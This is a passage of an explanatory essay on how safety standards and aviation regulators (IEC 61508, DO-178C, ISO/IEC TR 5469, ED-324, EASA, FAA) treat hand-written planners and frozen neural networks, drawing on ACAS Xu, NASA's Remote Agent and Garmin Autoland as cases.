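Ginsberg acknowledged that a computer running a planner is itself a collection of gates, so the argument might seem to rule out planning altogether. Ginsberg answered with an intuition that people solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do" and that programs could do the same. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) stated the trade-off more exactly. It is trivial to construct a universal plan that satisfies even the strongest form of completeness if the plan may take up unlimited space, as a complete table does, or unlimited time, as an exhaustive search does. The difficulty comes from requiring the plan to be both small and fast.

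### Collision avoidance from table to network

Aircraft collision avoidance has used both a table and a network. ACAS X is a family of systems, developed for the FAA, that warn of a possible mid-air collision and advise a manoeuvre. Its designers did not write rules for each encounter. They wrote a model of how two aircraft may move, assigned a very high cost to a collision and small costs to unnecessary alerts, and had a computer work out the best advice for every state by dynamic programming. This method works backwards from the end of an encounter, using

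Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′),

where C is the immediate cost of advice a in state s, P is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the advice available there. The result is a table of expected costs, and the aircraft's computer picks the advice with the lowest cost. All the planning takes place before the flight.

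ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated, and the previous advice. Its five outputs are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to either side. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for avionics hardware. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to approximate the table, cutting the memory by a factor of about 1,000. In their simulations, the network performed about as well as the table.

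In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a version made of 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 fit into about 2.4 megabytes. By Ginsberg's reasoning, so few numbers could not reproduce an arbitrary 2-gigabyte table. The compression works because nearby states usually call for similar advice and the networks only approximate the table.

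An approximation may be wrong between the points engineers have tested, so Katz and colleagues set out to prove properties over whole ranges of inputs. Every hidden unit in these networks either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once each unit's behavior is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can determine whether any input in the range violates the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of behavior. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids most of these combinations by postponing the choice for each unit until the calculation requires it.

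They checked ten properties. For one network, they proved that when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is always a strong right turn. They also found violations. One property required a network to either repeat its advice or report no conflict after a "weak left" advisory with a large vertical separation, and Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Such proofs cover only the properties someone has written down, and, like the table, they inherit the original model's assumptions about how aircraft and pilots behave.

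### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA tested an onboard planner on its Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. The software, Remote Agent, had a planner, an executive that carried out plans, and a diagnosis component called Livingstone. Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that for this experiment controllers gave it only two standing goals: to spend an hour a day on navigation and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

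The planner filled in the rest from a model of the spacecraft. To navigate, the spacecraft had to photograph asteroids, and pointing the camera at them might require a turn. Thrusting required 2,416 watts and a constant direction, and the engine had to be in standby immediately before and after. The search started from an incomplete plan, added activities and constraints, and backtracked when they conflicted. A finished plan had 15 to 25 executable activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute. When the experimenters simulated a camera switch stuck on, the executive tried several repairs, abandoned the plan and requested another, and the planner produced one that left the camera on.

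The search engine was general-purpose, and the team expected to reuse it on other missions with new models, so most of the testing focused on the model. The team ran 269 tests of the planner on ordinary workstations and repeated them for six releases. They ran more than 300 tests on a faster simulator of the flight computer, but only ten on each of two more realistic testbeds and two on the most realistic one. Realistic tests ran no faster than the mission itself, and on one testbed the team ran only ten in four weeks.

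Many faults surfaced after formal testing ended. The tests allowed for turns of at most 20 minutes, but real ones could take more than an hour. Another problem depended on a particular combination of three durations, and the automatically generated tests covered combinations of only two. In most of these late cases, the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan in the time allowed.

The planner might have to replan at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. The engineers studied the model to find 25 moments when the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between those moments. These tests, about one for every 2,000 possible start times, revealed two more bugs. The engineers also estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of start times, and prepared procedures for that case.

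The flight began on 17 May. The planner backtracked much more than it had in a rehearsal the day before, which alarmed the team until they traced the difference to a file of asteroids that differed between the spacecraft and the ground. The plan was correct. The next morning, however, the ion engine was still running after the plan called for it to stop, because two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

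The fault was in the executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive in 1997, as they report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A thread checked whether anything had changed and, if nothing had, went to sleep until the next signal. If a signal came after the check but before the sleep, the thread missed it. They found the error with a model checker, a program that explores every order in which threads can interleave. Building a simplified model of the code took them about twelve person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. The version of the error that appeared in flight never occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing.

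The team stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete and prepared a six-hour scenario for the rest. They had a patch, but the project's managers thought it hadn't been tested enough to install and that the fault was unlikely to recur. The second run, on 21 May, completed the remaining objectives. A conventional program with several threads could have deadlocked in the same way, so the experiment's most serious failure in flight is little evidence about the risk of letting software compose its own plans. The late faults on the ground are better evidence, because they came from interactions within the model.

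### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland takes over a small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly it. A person on board can start it by pressing a button, or it engages itself after the pilot stops responding. It then picks an airport and a runway, flies there, lands and stops. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists the Piper M600, the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet as certified with the system in 2020.

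Garmin has not published the certified code, but a patent, *Emergency autoland system* (Haskins, Duerksen and colleagues, 2021), describes how such a system could work. The computer finds airports within range and scores each runway from −1 to 1 on attributes such as length, weather and travel time. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and chooses the runway with the highest total. It then builds a route around terrain and bad weather. If the weather blocks every route, it raises the limit on weather severity until it finds one.

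The weights matter as much as the procedure. In an invented example, runway A scores 0.9 for length, 0.2 for weather and 0.8 for travel time, and runway B scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. If weather has a weight of 2 and the others 1, B wins by 2.9 to 2.1. If travel time has the weight of 2 instead, A wins by 2.7 to 2.5. Twin and Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*, based on interviews with Garmin's engineers, reports that each aircraft's manufacturer sets the weights. Piper, for example, wanted runways of at least 5,000 feet but would accept 4,500 if there was no alternative. Garmin's test pilots checked whether they would have made the same choices as the system.

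Autoland can change its destination as the weather changes, until the final approach. But the FAA warns other pilots that Autoland does not check official notices of closed or shortened runways, detect other traffic, or have information about people and equipment on the runway. It could therefore choose the runway that is best according to its data even though that runway is closed.

Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes Garmin's statement confirming the activation. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the system engaged automatically after the aircraft lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The two pilots were conscious and chose to monitor the system instead of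 switching it off. The flight, from Aspen, was already bound for the airport where it landed, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The event is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but weaker evidence of how well it chooses between airports.

### Is a planner only a fixed algorithm?

Engineers could treat these planners as ordinary programs because the search code does not change in use, and the map, the goal and the action model are data, like the list that a sorting program receives. Bernard and colleagues made a version of this argument for Remote Agent. They called its autonomous behaviour "not qualitatively different" from a spacecraft's conventional fault protection, which also issues commands based on the current state. They also said that people could predict Remote Agent's behaviour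 within an envelope and gain confidence in it by testing.

A planner's search code is a fixed algorithm, but so is the Python interpreter, and nobody would approve flight software written in Python after inspecting only the interpreter. An action model and a goal play much the same role for a planner as a program does for the interpreter, since together they determine what the machine will do. Verifying the search code is useful, but most of what could go wrong is in the action model and the plans that follow from it.

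Remote Agent's fault records fit this reply. The team filed 233 problem reports about the planner. Fewer than 10% concerned its search engine, and the last of those dates from September 1998, eight months before the flight. About 45% concerned the model, and the team kept filing new ones until the end. *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, by Smith, Millar and colleagues, including several of the same engineers, states that autonomous flight software poses testing challenges that traditional flight software does not. The two positions are compatible, because a planner can be the same kind of thing as older software and still have far more behaviour to check.

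People could at least read what they had to check in a hand-written planner. Remote Agent's model contained rules such as "do not take images while thrusting", and a spacecraft engineer could judge each one without understanding the search. A general proof about the search then showed that every plan would obey those rules. Readers of the model could still miss how several rules interacted, as the case of the three durations showed.

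A frozen network trained to produce the same plans as a hand-written planner would be just as fixed, but it would have no separate list of actions and rules for an engineer to review.

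## What general safety standards require of software behaviour

The requirements in general safety standards concern whether developers specified the software's behaviour in advance, whether each part of the program traces back to that specification, and whether the program stays the same after approval. The standards contain no test for whether software is an agent. A planner that composes a new route every morning can therefore meet the requirements, and a program that does the same arithmetic in the same order every time can fail them if nobody can say which requirement its numbers implement.

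### Safety functions and integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. A safety function brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it in one, when a particular hazard arises. The delivery robot, for example, might have a safety function that stops its wheels when a person comes too close. After analysing the hazards, the developers assign each safety function a safety integrity level, or SIL. The robot as a whole has no SIL, and its planner has one only if a safety function depends on it.

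| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in frequent or continuous use | Chance of failing when needed, for a function in rare use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

At SIL 2, the robot's stop function may fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running.

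Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware from the failure rates of its components. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures are systematic, which means they come from design mistakes and recur whenever the same conditions do. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, accepts that nobody can generally put a probability on systematic failures, but it lets developers claim the target rate if they have met all the standard's requirements. For software, the SIL therefore mainly determines which development techniques to use. Part 3 of the draft covers software, and BSI, the British standards body, has posted its scope for comment. Part 3 requires developers to specify the software safety functions and grades the techniques by how much confidence the software needs to provide.

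### Tracing code to requirements

DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011, is the standard that the FAA and other aviation authorities accept for software on aircraft. It assigns software a level according to the worst effect a failure could have, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers have to link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the delivery robot, one such chain might be:

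| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| High-level requirement | The planner shall return no path within 0.5 m of a pedestrian's predicted position |
| Low-level requirement | Discard each candidate path whose smallest distance to a predicted position is below 0.5 m |
| Source code | `if min_distance(path, forecast) < 0.5: discard(path)` |
| Tests | A pedestrian 0.4 m from the path, then one 0.6 m from it |

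A reviewer can follow the chain in either direction. Starting from the line of code, the reviewer can find out why it is there.

Structural coverage helps to find code that no requirement calls for. The developers write tests from the requirements, run them and record which parts of the program they executed. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement, and level B adds both outcomes of every decision. Level A also requires evidence that each condition within a decision can change its outcome by itself. For the decision `clear and (charged or near_door)`, four of the eight possible combinations of conditions can be enough to show this. If no test executes a line, the developers have to explain why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or the line may do something that nobody asked for.

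The search that steered a robot across a sixteen-cell yard fits this scheme well. The requirements don't list its plans, but developers can require the planner to be sound and every plan to be as short as possible. Each line of the search code serves one of those requirements. Developers can therefore specify behaviour in advance by specifying what all the outputs must have in common, so a program that composes its own plans can comply.

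### Repeatable but unspecified

Engineers sometimes say that neural networks are unsuitable for safety functions because they are random. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at Analog Devices, mentions non-determinism among its objections to AI. The objection would be serious if it were true of networks in general, because safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves deterministically (IET, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, 2024).

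A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, because it only multiplies and adds stored numbers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that AI models are often deterministic even though their outputs seem probabilistic. They seem that way because the environment has too many possible states for anyone to predict the model's response to each.

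Some programs can return different results for the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. To three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A graphics processor that adds numbers in whatever order they become available can therefore give slightly different results from one run to the next. Programs that use language models often choose each word partly at random. Engineers can remove both kinds of variation by fixing the order of the additions and always taking the most likely word.

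*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) cites research on networks whose decisions depended on the order in which they received their training data. Two training runs on the same data could therefore produce different planners, although each would repeat its own choices once frozen.

DO-178C calls for developers to analyse the longest time their software may take to run. This time is more predictable for a typical frozen network that outputs a path directly than for a search, because the network does the same amount of arithmetic for every scene. A search takes longer on some problems than on others, as Remote Agent's engineers found.

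The difficulty appears when a reviewer tries to trace the network's behaviour to requirements. The code that runs a simple network may be no longer than this:

```
for each layer:
    x = weights[layer] × x + offsets[layer]
    replace every negative number in x with zero
```

One test scene executes every statement and will almost certainly produce both positive and negative numbers, so it can give full branch coverage. The same would be true with random numbers in place of the trained weights. TR 5469 says that developers can measure structural coverage on code describing a model, but that the result is less expressive than for traditional code and covering the range of inputs can be difficult.

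DO-178C lets developers supply some data separately from the code, as "parameter data items". They can verify this data separately by showing, among other things, that each element has the correct value. That works for a table of runway lengths, but nobody can say what the correct value is for one weight among thousands. The developers could declare the whole file of weights a low-level requirement, and the code would trace to it perfectly. But they would still have to show that the weights implement the half-metre rule, so the same gap would remain one level up.

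TR 5469 attributes this gap to how training works. The training data and a formula that scores the network's errors replace a written specification, so a reviewer has no individual statements to trace. The report also warns that developers cannot test each safety measure separately. If they add wheelchair scenes to the training data to make the robot more careful around wheelchairs, they may also change how it passes pushchairs. In the hand-written planner, they could add a wheelchair rule and check in the code that it doesn't affect the other rules.

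### The "artificial intelligence" entry in IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508-3, from 2010, mentions AI by name. Its tables list development techniques with a recommendation for each SIL. Table A.2, on software architecture, includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction", followed by "dynamic reconfiguration". Analog Devices reports that the AI entry has no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at every higher level. The ratings for dynamic reconfiguration are the same. Developers may still use a "not recommended" technique if they justify it and the safety assessor agrees.

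The wording of the entry supports reading it as covering only the use of AI to correct faults while a system is running, though Analog Devices takes it as guidance on AI in general. The entries around it in the table are nearly all ways of coping with faults, such as error-detecting codes, retrying a failed operation and graceful degradation, which means dropping less important functions when something breaks. Part 7 of the standard, which describes the techniques, even says that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way". Analog Devices quotes this as a hopeful sign, and it would be an odd way to describe a technology that the standard ruled out altogether.

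The narrower reading of Table A.2 seems correct, but it helps the maker of a learned planner very little, because the planner would still have to satisfy the rest of Part 3. TR 5469 goes through the standard's tables one by one and finds many techniques applicable to AI, including black-box testing, performance testing and impact analysis of changes. But it finds coding standards very difficult to apply to the models themselves and formal proof hardly possible for a whole AI application, so the manufacturer could still lack the evidence an assessor needs.

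Dynamic reconfiguration originally meant moving a system's functions onto its remaining hardware after a fault. TR 5469 suggests that it could also describe a robot that adjusts its own weights by learning while it operates, as distinct from regular updates that its maker controls. A frozen planner does neither, because it changes the robot's route without changing the software.

EN 50128, the 2011 European standard for railway software, also listed AI for fault correction and discouraged it at the higher integrity levels. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023.

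TR 5469 describes both entries in IEC 61508-3 as under review. IEC (2026) lists the third edition of Part 3 as still in development, with voting closed on 13 November 2026. One change puts guidance on data-driven systems in its own annex. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The 2025 draft of Part 1 also brings AI within the standard's scope by sorting software into technology classes, and refers readers to TR 5469 for those classes.

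### Classes and usage levels

TR 5469 has two classification scales, one for the technology and one for its use. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no binding requirements.

Class I is AI technology that developers can build and review using existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are insufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary safety properties. In Class III, the standards are insufficient and developers cannot identify such methods. One component can contain elements of different classes. For example, the software library that multiplies a network's matrices may be in Class I while the trained model running on it is in Class II or III.

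The usage levels depend on what the AI does in the finished system:

| Level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in a safety-relevant system and can make automated decisions | A network that triggers the robot's emergency stop |
| A2 | Runs in such a system but cannot make automated decisions | A network that diagnoses wear in the brakes |
| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can make automated decisions | A model that fills in a route table before the robot goes into use |
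| B2 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | A model that helps to design a brake-wear display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A planner that affects how often the robot has to stop |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A network that chooses the robot's greeting |

The illustrations are invented, although the one for level C follows an example in the report. Combining the two scales gives this result:

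| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A footnote to the original table restricts levels A1 to C to systems that learn only during development. The AI may keep learning in use only at level D. The classification is therefore much stricter about a network that changes after approval than about one that composes its own plans.

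### Classifying two planners

Neither of the report's two worked examples covers planning. One describes a warehouse robot whose navigation software is isolated from its safety functions. It classifies only the network that builds a depth image for the protective stop, which it places at level A1 and in Class II. Classifying the delivery robot's planner therefore requires applying the definitions directly.

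The first step is to determine the usage level, which depends on how the rest of the robot works. If the city relies on the planner to keep paths half a metre from pedestrians, the planner performs a safety function and makes automated decisions, which puts it at level A1. If a separate scanner stops the wheels whenever someone is too close, the planner is outside the safety function. But a bad planner would make the scanner act more often, so the planner belongs at level C. To claim level D, the manufacturer would have to show that the planner has no effect on the safety function, perhaps because the scanner would work equally well however often the planner steered towards people. The classification is the same whether the planner is a hand-written search or a trained network.

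Hand-written and learned planners belong to different technology classes. A hand-written planner is in Class I because engineers wrote its rules and set its parameters, and an ordinary safety review can assess the knowledge they put in. Existing standards would also apply if a simple search didn't count as AI.

The developers have to ask whether existing standards are sufficient for the learned planner. They might be for the sixteen-cell yard, since the developers can check the network on every problem, and TR 5469 in some cases counts models that people have analysed and verified after training as Class I. Developers could not check every situation for a network that drives through streets full of pedestrians.

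The street planner is therefore in Class II or III, depending on whether other methods can provide the missing evidence. In the warehouse example, the developers have to define what counts as a correct output for a given input, what range of inputs to test and when testing is complete. The half-metre rule makes it easy to define a correct output, since a short program can measure every path the network returns.

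Testing alone may not provide sufficient evidence that the network follows the rule. If the developers test ten million randomly chosen scenes and find no violation, they can be 95% confident that the network breaks the rule in fewer than about 3 in 10 million scenes. But the robot plans ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, so that result is compatible with one violation every 93 hours. If every violation counted as a dangerous failure and the scenes were independent, showing a rate below the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour would take about 11 billion scenes without a violation. The developers would probably also need proofs about the network, like those Katz and colleagues produced for small collision-avoidance networks.

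Other requirements are harder to test. If the city wanted the robot to pass schools considerately, the developers would first have to agree on which paths are considerate. Ladkin calls a domain precise to the extent that questions about it have determinate answers, and vague otherwise. A learned planner has a reasonable chance of reaching Class II if its requirements are precise, but it may stay in Class III if its safety depends on vague ones. According to the report, no adequate methods are known for Class III at any level from A1 to C.

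### Planners inside a feedback loop

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 doesn't fit control systems, and gives NASA's NF-15B as one example. On this modified fighter, a neural network adjusted the controls so that the pilot could fly normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Ladkin quotes a passage that divides AI into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model and resembles an ordinary software library. But the NF-15B's network is part of the controller. It helps produce commands rather than predictions, and a wrong command can cause harm, so engineers cannot treat it like a library.

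The published text of TR 5469 answers part of this criticism because it divides AI differently. In its description, the model computes an output from inputs and parameters, and the parameters hold most of the knowledge about the application. A frozen network fits that description whether it outputs predictions or steering commands. The report says that developers can often assess the model's implementation with existing methods, and that complex learned parameters are the major challenge.

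Ladkin's point about feedback is harder to answer. TR 5469 describes an AI system as acquiring data, deriving knowledge from them and processing inputs into outputs. According to a note, its diagram of these stages omits the feedback loops of systems that are closely tied into decision-making or that change the real world. Every robot planner is in such a loop. If the planner makes a poor choice, the robot ends up somewhere different, and the next scene may be unlike anything in the test set. Tests on recorded scenes can miss this, because the recordings stay the same whatever the planner does.

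ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts. The first sets requirements for processes, methods and architectures for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance. The third gives examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The specification matters for learned planners because the 2025 draft of IEC 61508-1 covers Class II software only in combination with it. Aviation is dealing with trained components separately, in ED-324/ARP6983.

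### A whole mission without autonomy

TR 5469 also includes a table of automation levels adapted from ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology. The delivery robot could appear at any of them:

| Level | What the system does | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can change its own operating domain or goals without outside intervention, control or oversight | Gives up deliveries and starts mapping the town |
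| Full automation | Performs its entire mission without outside intervention | Plans and completes the delivery alone |
| High automation | Performs parts of its mission without outside intervention | Needs a person to steer it across roads |
| Conditional automation | Sustains a specific task while someone stands ready to take over | Drives while a remote operator watches |
| Partial automation | Automates some sub-functions under outside control | Keeps to the path while an operator sets the speed |
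| Assistance | Assists an operator | Warns the operator of obstacles |
| No automation | Leaves the operator in full control | Follows a remote control |

Only the top level counts as autonomous. In the table, full automation and the levels below it are "heteronomous", meaning governed from outside. A robot that plans its whole route and replans around a parked van is still heteronomous if someone else chose the customer's door as its goal. Remote Agent was heteronomous too, since ground controllers gave it its two standing goals. The refund loop, which Anthropic would call an agent, is also heteronomous. Replacing a hand-written planner with a trained one doesn't change the classification, because the table's levels don't depend on how a plan is produced.

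This definition works only if "goals" excludes the intermediate goals that a planner generates. Otherwise STRIPS, a program from 1970, would count as autonomous because it turned unmet preconditions into new goals. Whether a system has changed its operating domain also depends on how its makers defined that domain. A robot that leaves a blocked footpath for the road has changed its domain if its makers approved it only for footpaths, but not if they allowed roads as a last resort.

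The result also depends on how broadly someone states the goal. A company might tell a system to deliver one parcel, to run a delivery service or to make a profit. A system told to make a profit could abandon parcels for another business and still be pursuing its given goal, so it would remain heteronomous as long as it stayed within its operating domain. Its developers would find it far harder to specify acceptable behaviour in advance, and an assessor would face that difficulty whichever row of the table the system was in.

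## How regulators treat components that have been trained

Regulators sort trained components mainly by whether they continue learning in service, how they were trained, how much harm a failure could do and how much control a person keeps. None of these criteria concerns planning as such, so a frozen network that chooses routes usually comes under the same rules as one that recognises runways, provided the training method, possible harm and human role are alike.

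### The draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983

In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in aviation. Its main project is a standard for components built with machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft to the FAA, reports that the committee thinks a new standard is necessary because standards such as DO-178C are written for software that people design and whose code they trace to requirements, and nobody can trace the low-level design that a training program produces.

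The draft applies to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. In a flying version of the delivery robot, the constituent might contain the trained planner, the code that turns the scene into the network's input, and the code that turns the network's output into a path. Developers would assess all of this as one unit. The existing standards for ordinary software and hardware would still cover the motor controller and the radio.

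Issue 1 of the standard covers only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. It applies to functions up to assurance level C, where failures have major effects, but not to those that the safety assessment puts at level B (hazardous) or A (catastrophic). The committee has left reinforcement learning to issue 2.

A frozen planner always meets the "non-adaptive" condition, but whether it meets the condition on training depends on how it was trained. Julian, Lopez and colleagues used supervised learning to train collision-avoidance networks to reproduce a table of advice. Engineers could also train a network of the same size in a simulator by rewarding it for avoiding collisions. If both methods produced the same 13,305 parameters, the two networks would give the same advice in every encounter, yet only the one trained by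 supervised learning could come under issue 1.

The committee makes this distinction because an engineer with the table can look up the right answer for any test case and count the network's mistakes, while with reinforcement learning there may be no such answers. The evidence then depends on how well the simulator and the rewards match real flying. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, found no adequate certification route for such systems and proposed requirements for the simulated aircraft and environment as well as for the model. Still, an engineer can test any frozen planner against a rule such as a minimum distance from obstacles, however the planner was trained. The type of training is therefore a rough guide to the available evidence, and for some planners it will be a poor one.

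The limit on severity may exclude more learned planners than the limit on training does, because a planner whose mistakes could cause a mid-air collision would probably need a level above C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* sets out how developers might argue for a neural network at level A, but regulators have no agreed method for approving one.

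The committee has repeatedly missed its publication dates. In August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, it aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's annual report still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The working group's page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

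### Learning assurance

Developers who cannot trace a network's weights to requirements have to offer other evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) defines it as planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new data and be robust.

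For the flying delivery robot, the developers would first specify the conditions in which the planner has to work, such as wind speeds, light levels and the density of other traffic. EASA calls this specification the operational design domain. The developers would then collect data covering those conditions, train the network on one part and test it on another. Finally, they would move the network onto the aircraft's computer and check that the transfer had not changed its behaviour. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this last check has to take place in the assembled system. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, so EASA calls the process W-shaped.

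EASA also wants developers to put a number on how much worse the network might perform on new data. Suppose a test of n independent scenes gives an observed error rate ê. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate e satisfies

e ≤ ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The developers need about 15,000 test scenes to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most one percentage point above the observed rate.

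They need far more if they reuse the training scenes, because training has selected a network that does well on exactly those scenes. A simple way to allow for this is to count all N networks that training could have produced:

e ≤ ê + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A network with 13,305 32-bit parameters has 2⁴²⁵⁷⁶⁰ possible settings, so the same one-point margin would take about 1.5 billion scenes. Sharper bounds exist, but the gap explains why regulators insist on separate test data.

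Both formulas apply only if the scenes in service resemble the scenes in the test. Because a planner's choices affect which scenes it meets next, the developers would have to run at least part of the test with the new planner in control.

EASA sets objectives like these without specifying tools. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found that developers had little guidance on how to write an operational design domain. They proposed a tabular format and tried it on a collision-avoidance system that uses networks to compress its stored advice. They also note that networks alone lose some of the advice when they compress it, so other researchers have proposed a hybrid design, Safety Net, that saves memory and keeps the advice correct.

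### A deployed model as software

The ED-324 presentation states, "Once deployed, an ML model is software". In the committee's view, the model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, although developers may keep a list of known open problems. Treating a frozen model as software is reasonable, because engineers can copy it, rerun it and confirm that nobody has altered it.

"Correct" means something weaker here than it did for the planner in the sixteen-cell yard. That planner was sound, so every path it returned was legal on its map. For machine learning, the committee treats safety as performance at set thresholds and accepts some error. If a requirement allows one path in 10,000 to pass too close to an obstacle, a network that does so once in 20,000 paths is correct, even though its developers expect it to fail this way in service.

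Correcting a bad path can also take a lot of work. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that retraining a reinforcement-learning model may change its entire mapping from inputs to outputs, so the developers would have to certify a new model.

### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes "learned" AI, in which the model is frozen, as "fixed and deterministic algorithms". Developers assess it before use and assess each retrained version separately. "Learning" AI changes in service, so nobody can assess each version in advance. The FAA would have to judge the learning process instead, perhaps with repeated certification, and regards this as a research topic. It also advises engineers to treat AI as "an algorithm or computer", so that responsibility stays with the designer.

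In the same document, the FAA concludes that its existing software guidance is inadequate for learned AI because engineers cannot trace the weights to higher-level requirements. A frozen learned planner therefore counts as a fixed algorithm for the FAA but still needs a new kind of evidence. The two conclusions are consistent because a mapping can be fixed without anyone having written it down or reviewed it.

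Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case much like replacing a hand-written planner and leaving the rest of the program unchanged. Collins Aerospace makes a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and the company replaced the function's computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and test results. The company and the agency then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations and recorded it in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle unusual certification questions one project at a time.

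Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The network only gives advice, a pilot makes the decision, and the function is at level D, which means a failure would have minor effects. The FAA did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network is a small part of a larger system. The agreement is good evidence that a frozen network can replace a hand-written algorithm under existing US rules when little depends on it, but much weaker evidence that a network could steer the aircraft under those rules.

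The FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the draft concentrates on how developers build a model, while the FAA wants evidence about the finished one. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects developers to set requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence and sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Some of these properties need careful definition for a planner. If a tree stands in the middle of the route, paths to its left and right may be equally good, and a planner can correctly switch between them after a tiny change in the wind. A test that penalised every large change in output would fail this planner, and a test that compared each path with a single right answer would count half of the good paths as errors.

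### EASA's levels and the proposed rules

EASA classifies AI by how much authority a person gives it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) listed four levels, including a Level 0 that did not appear in its 2024 classification:

| Level | Division of authority | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system processes information with no link to decisions | A network that sorts old flight records |
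| 1 | The system informs or advises, and a person decides and acts | A network that recommends a cruising altitude |
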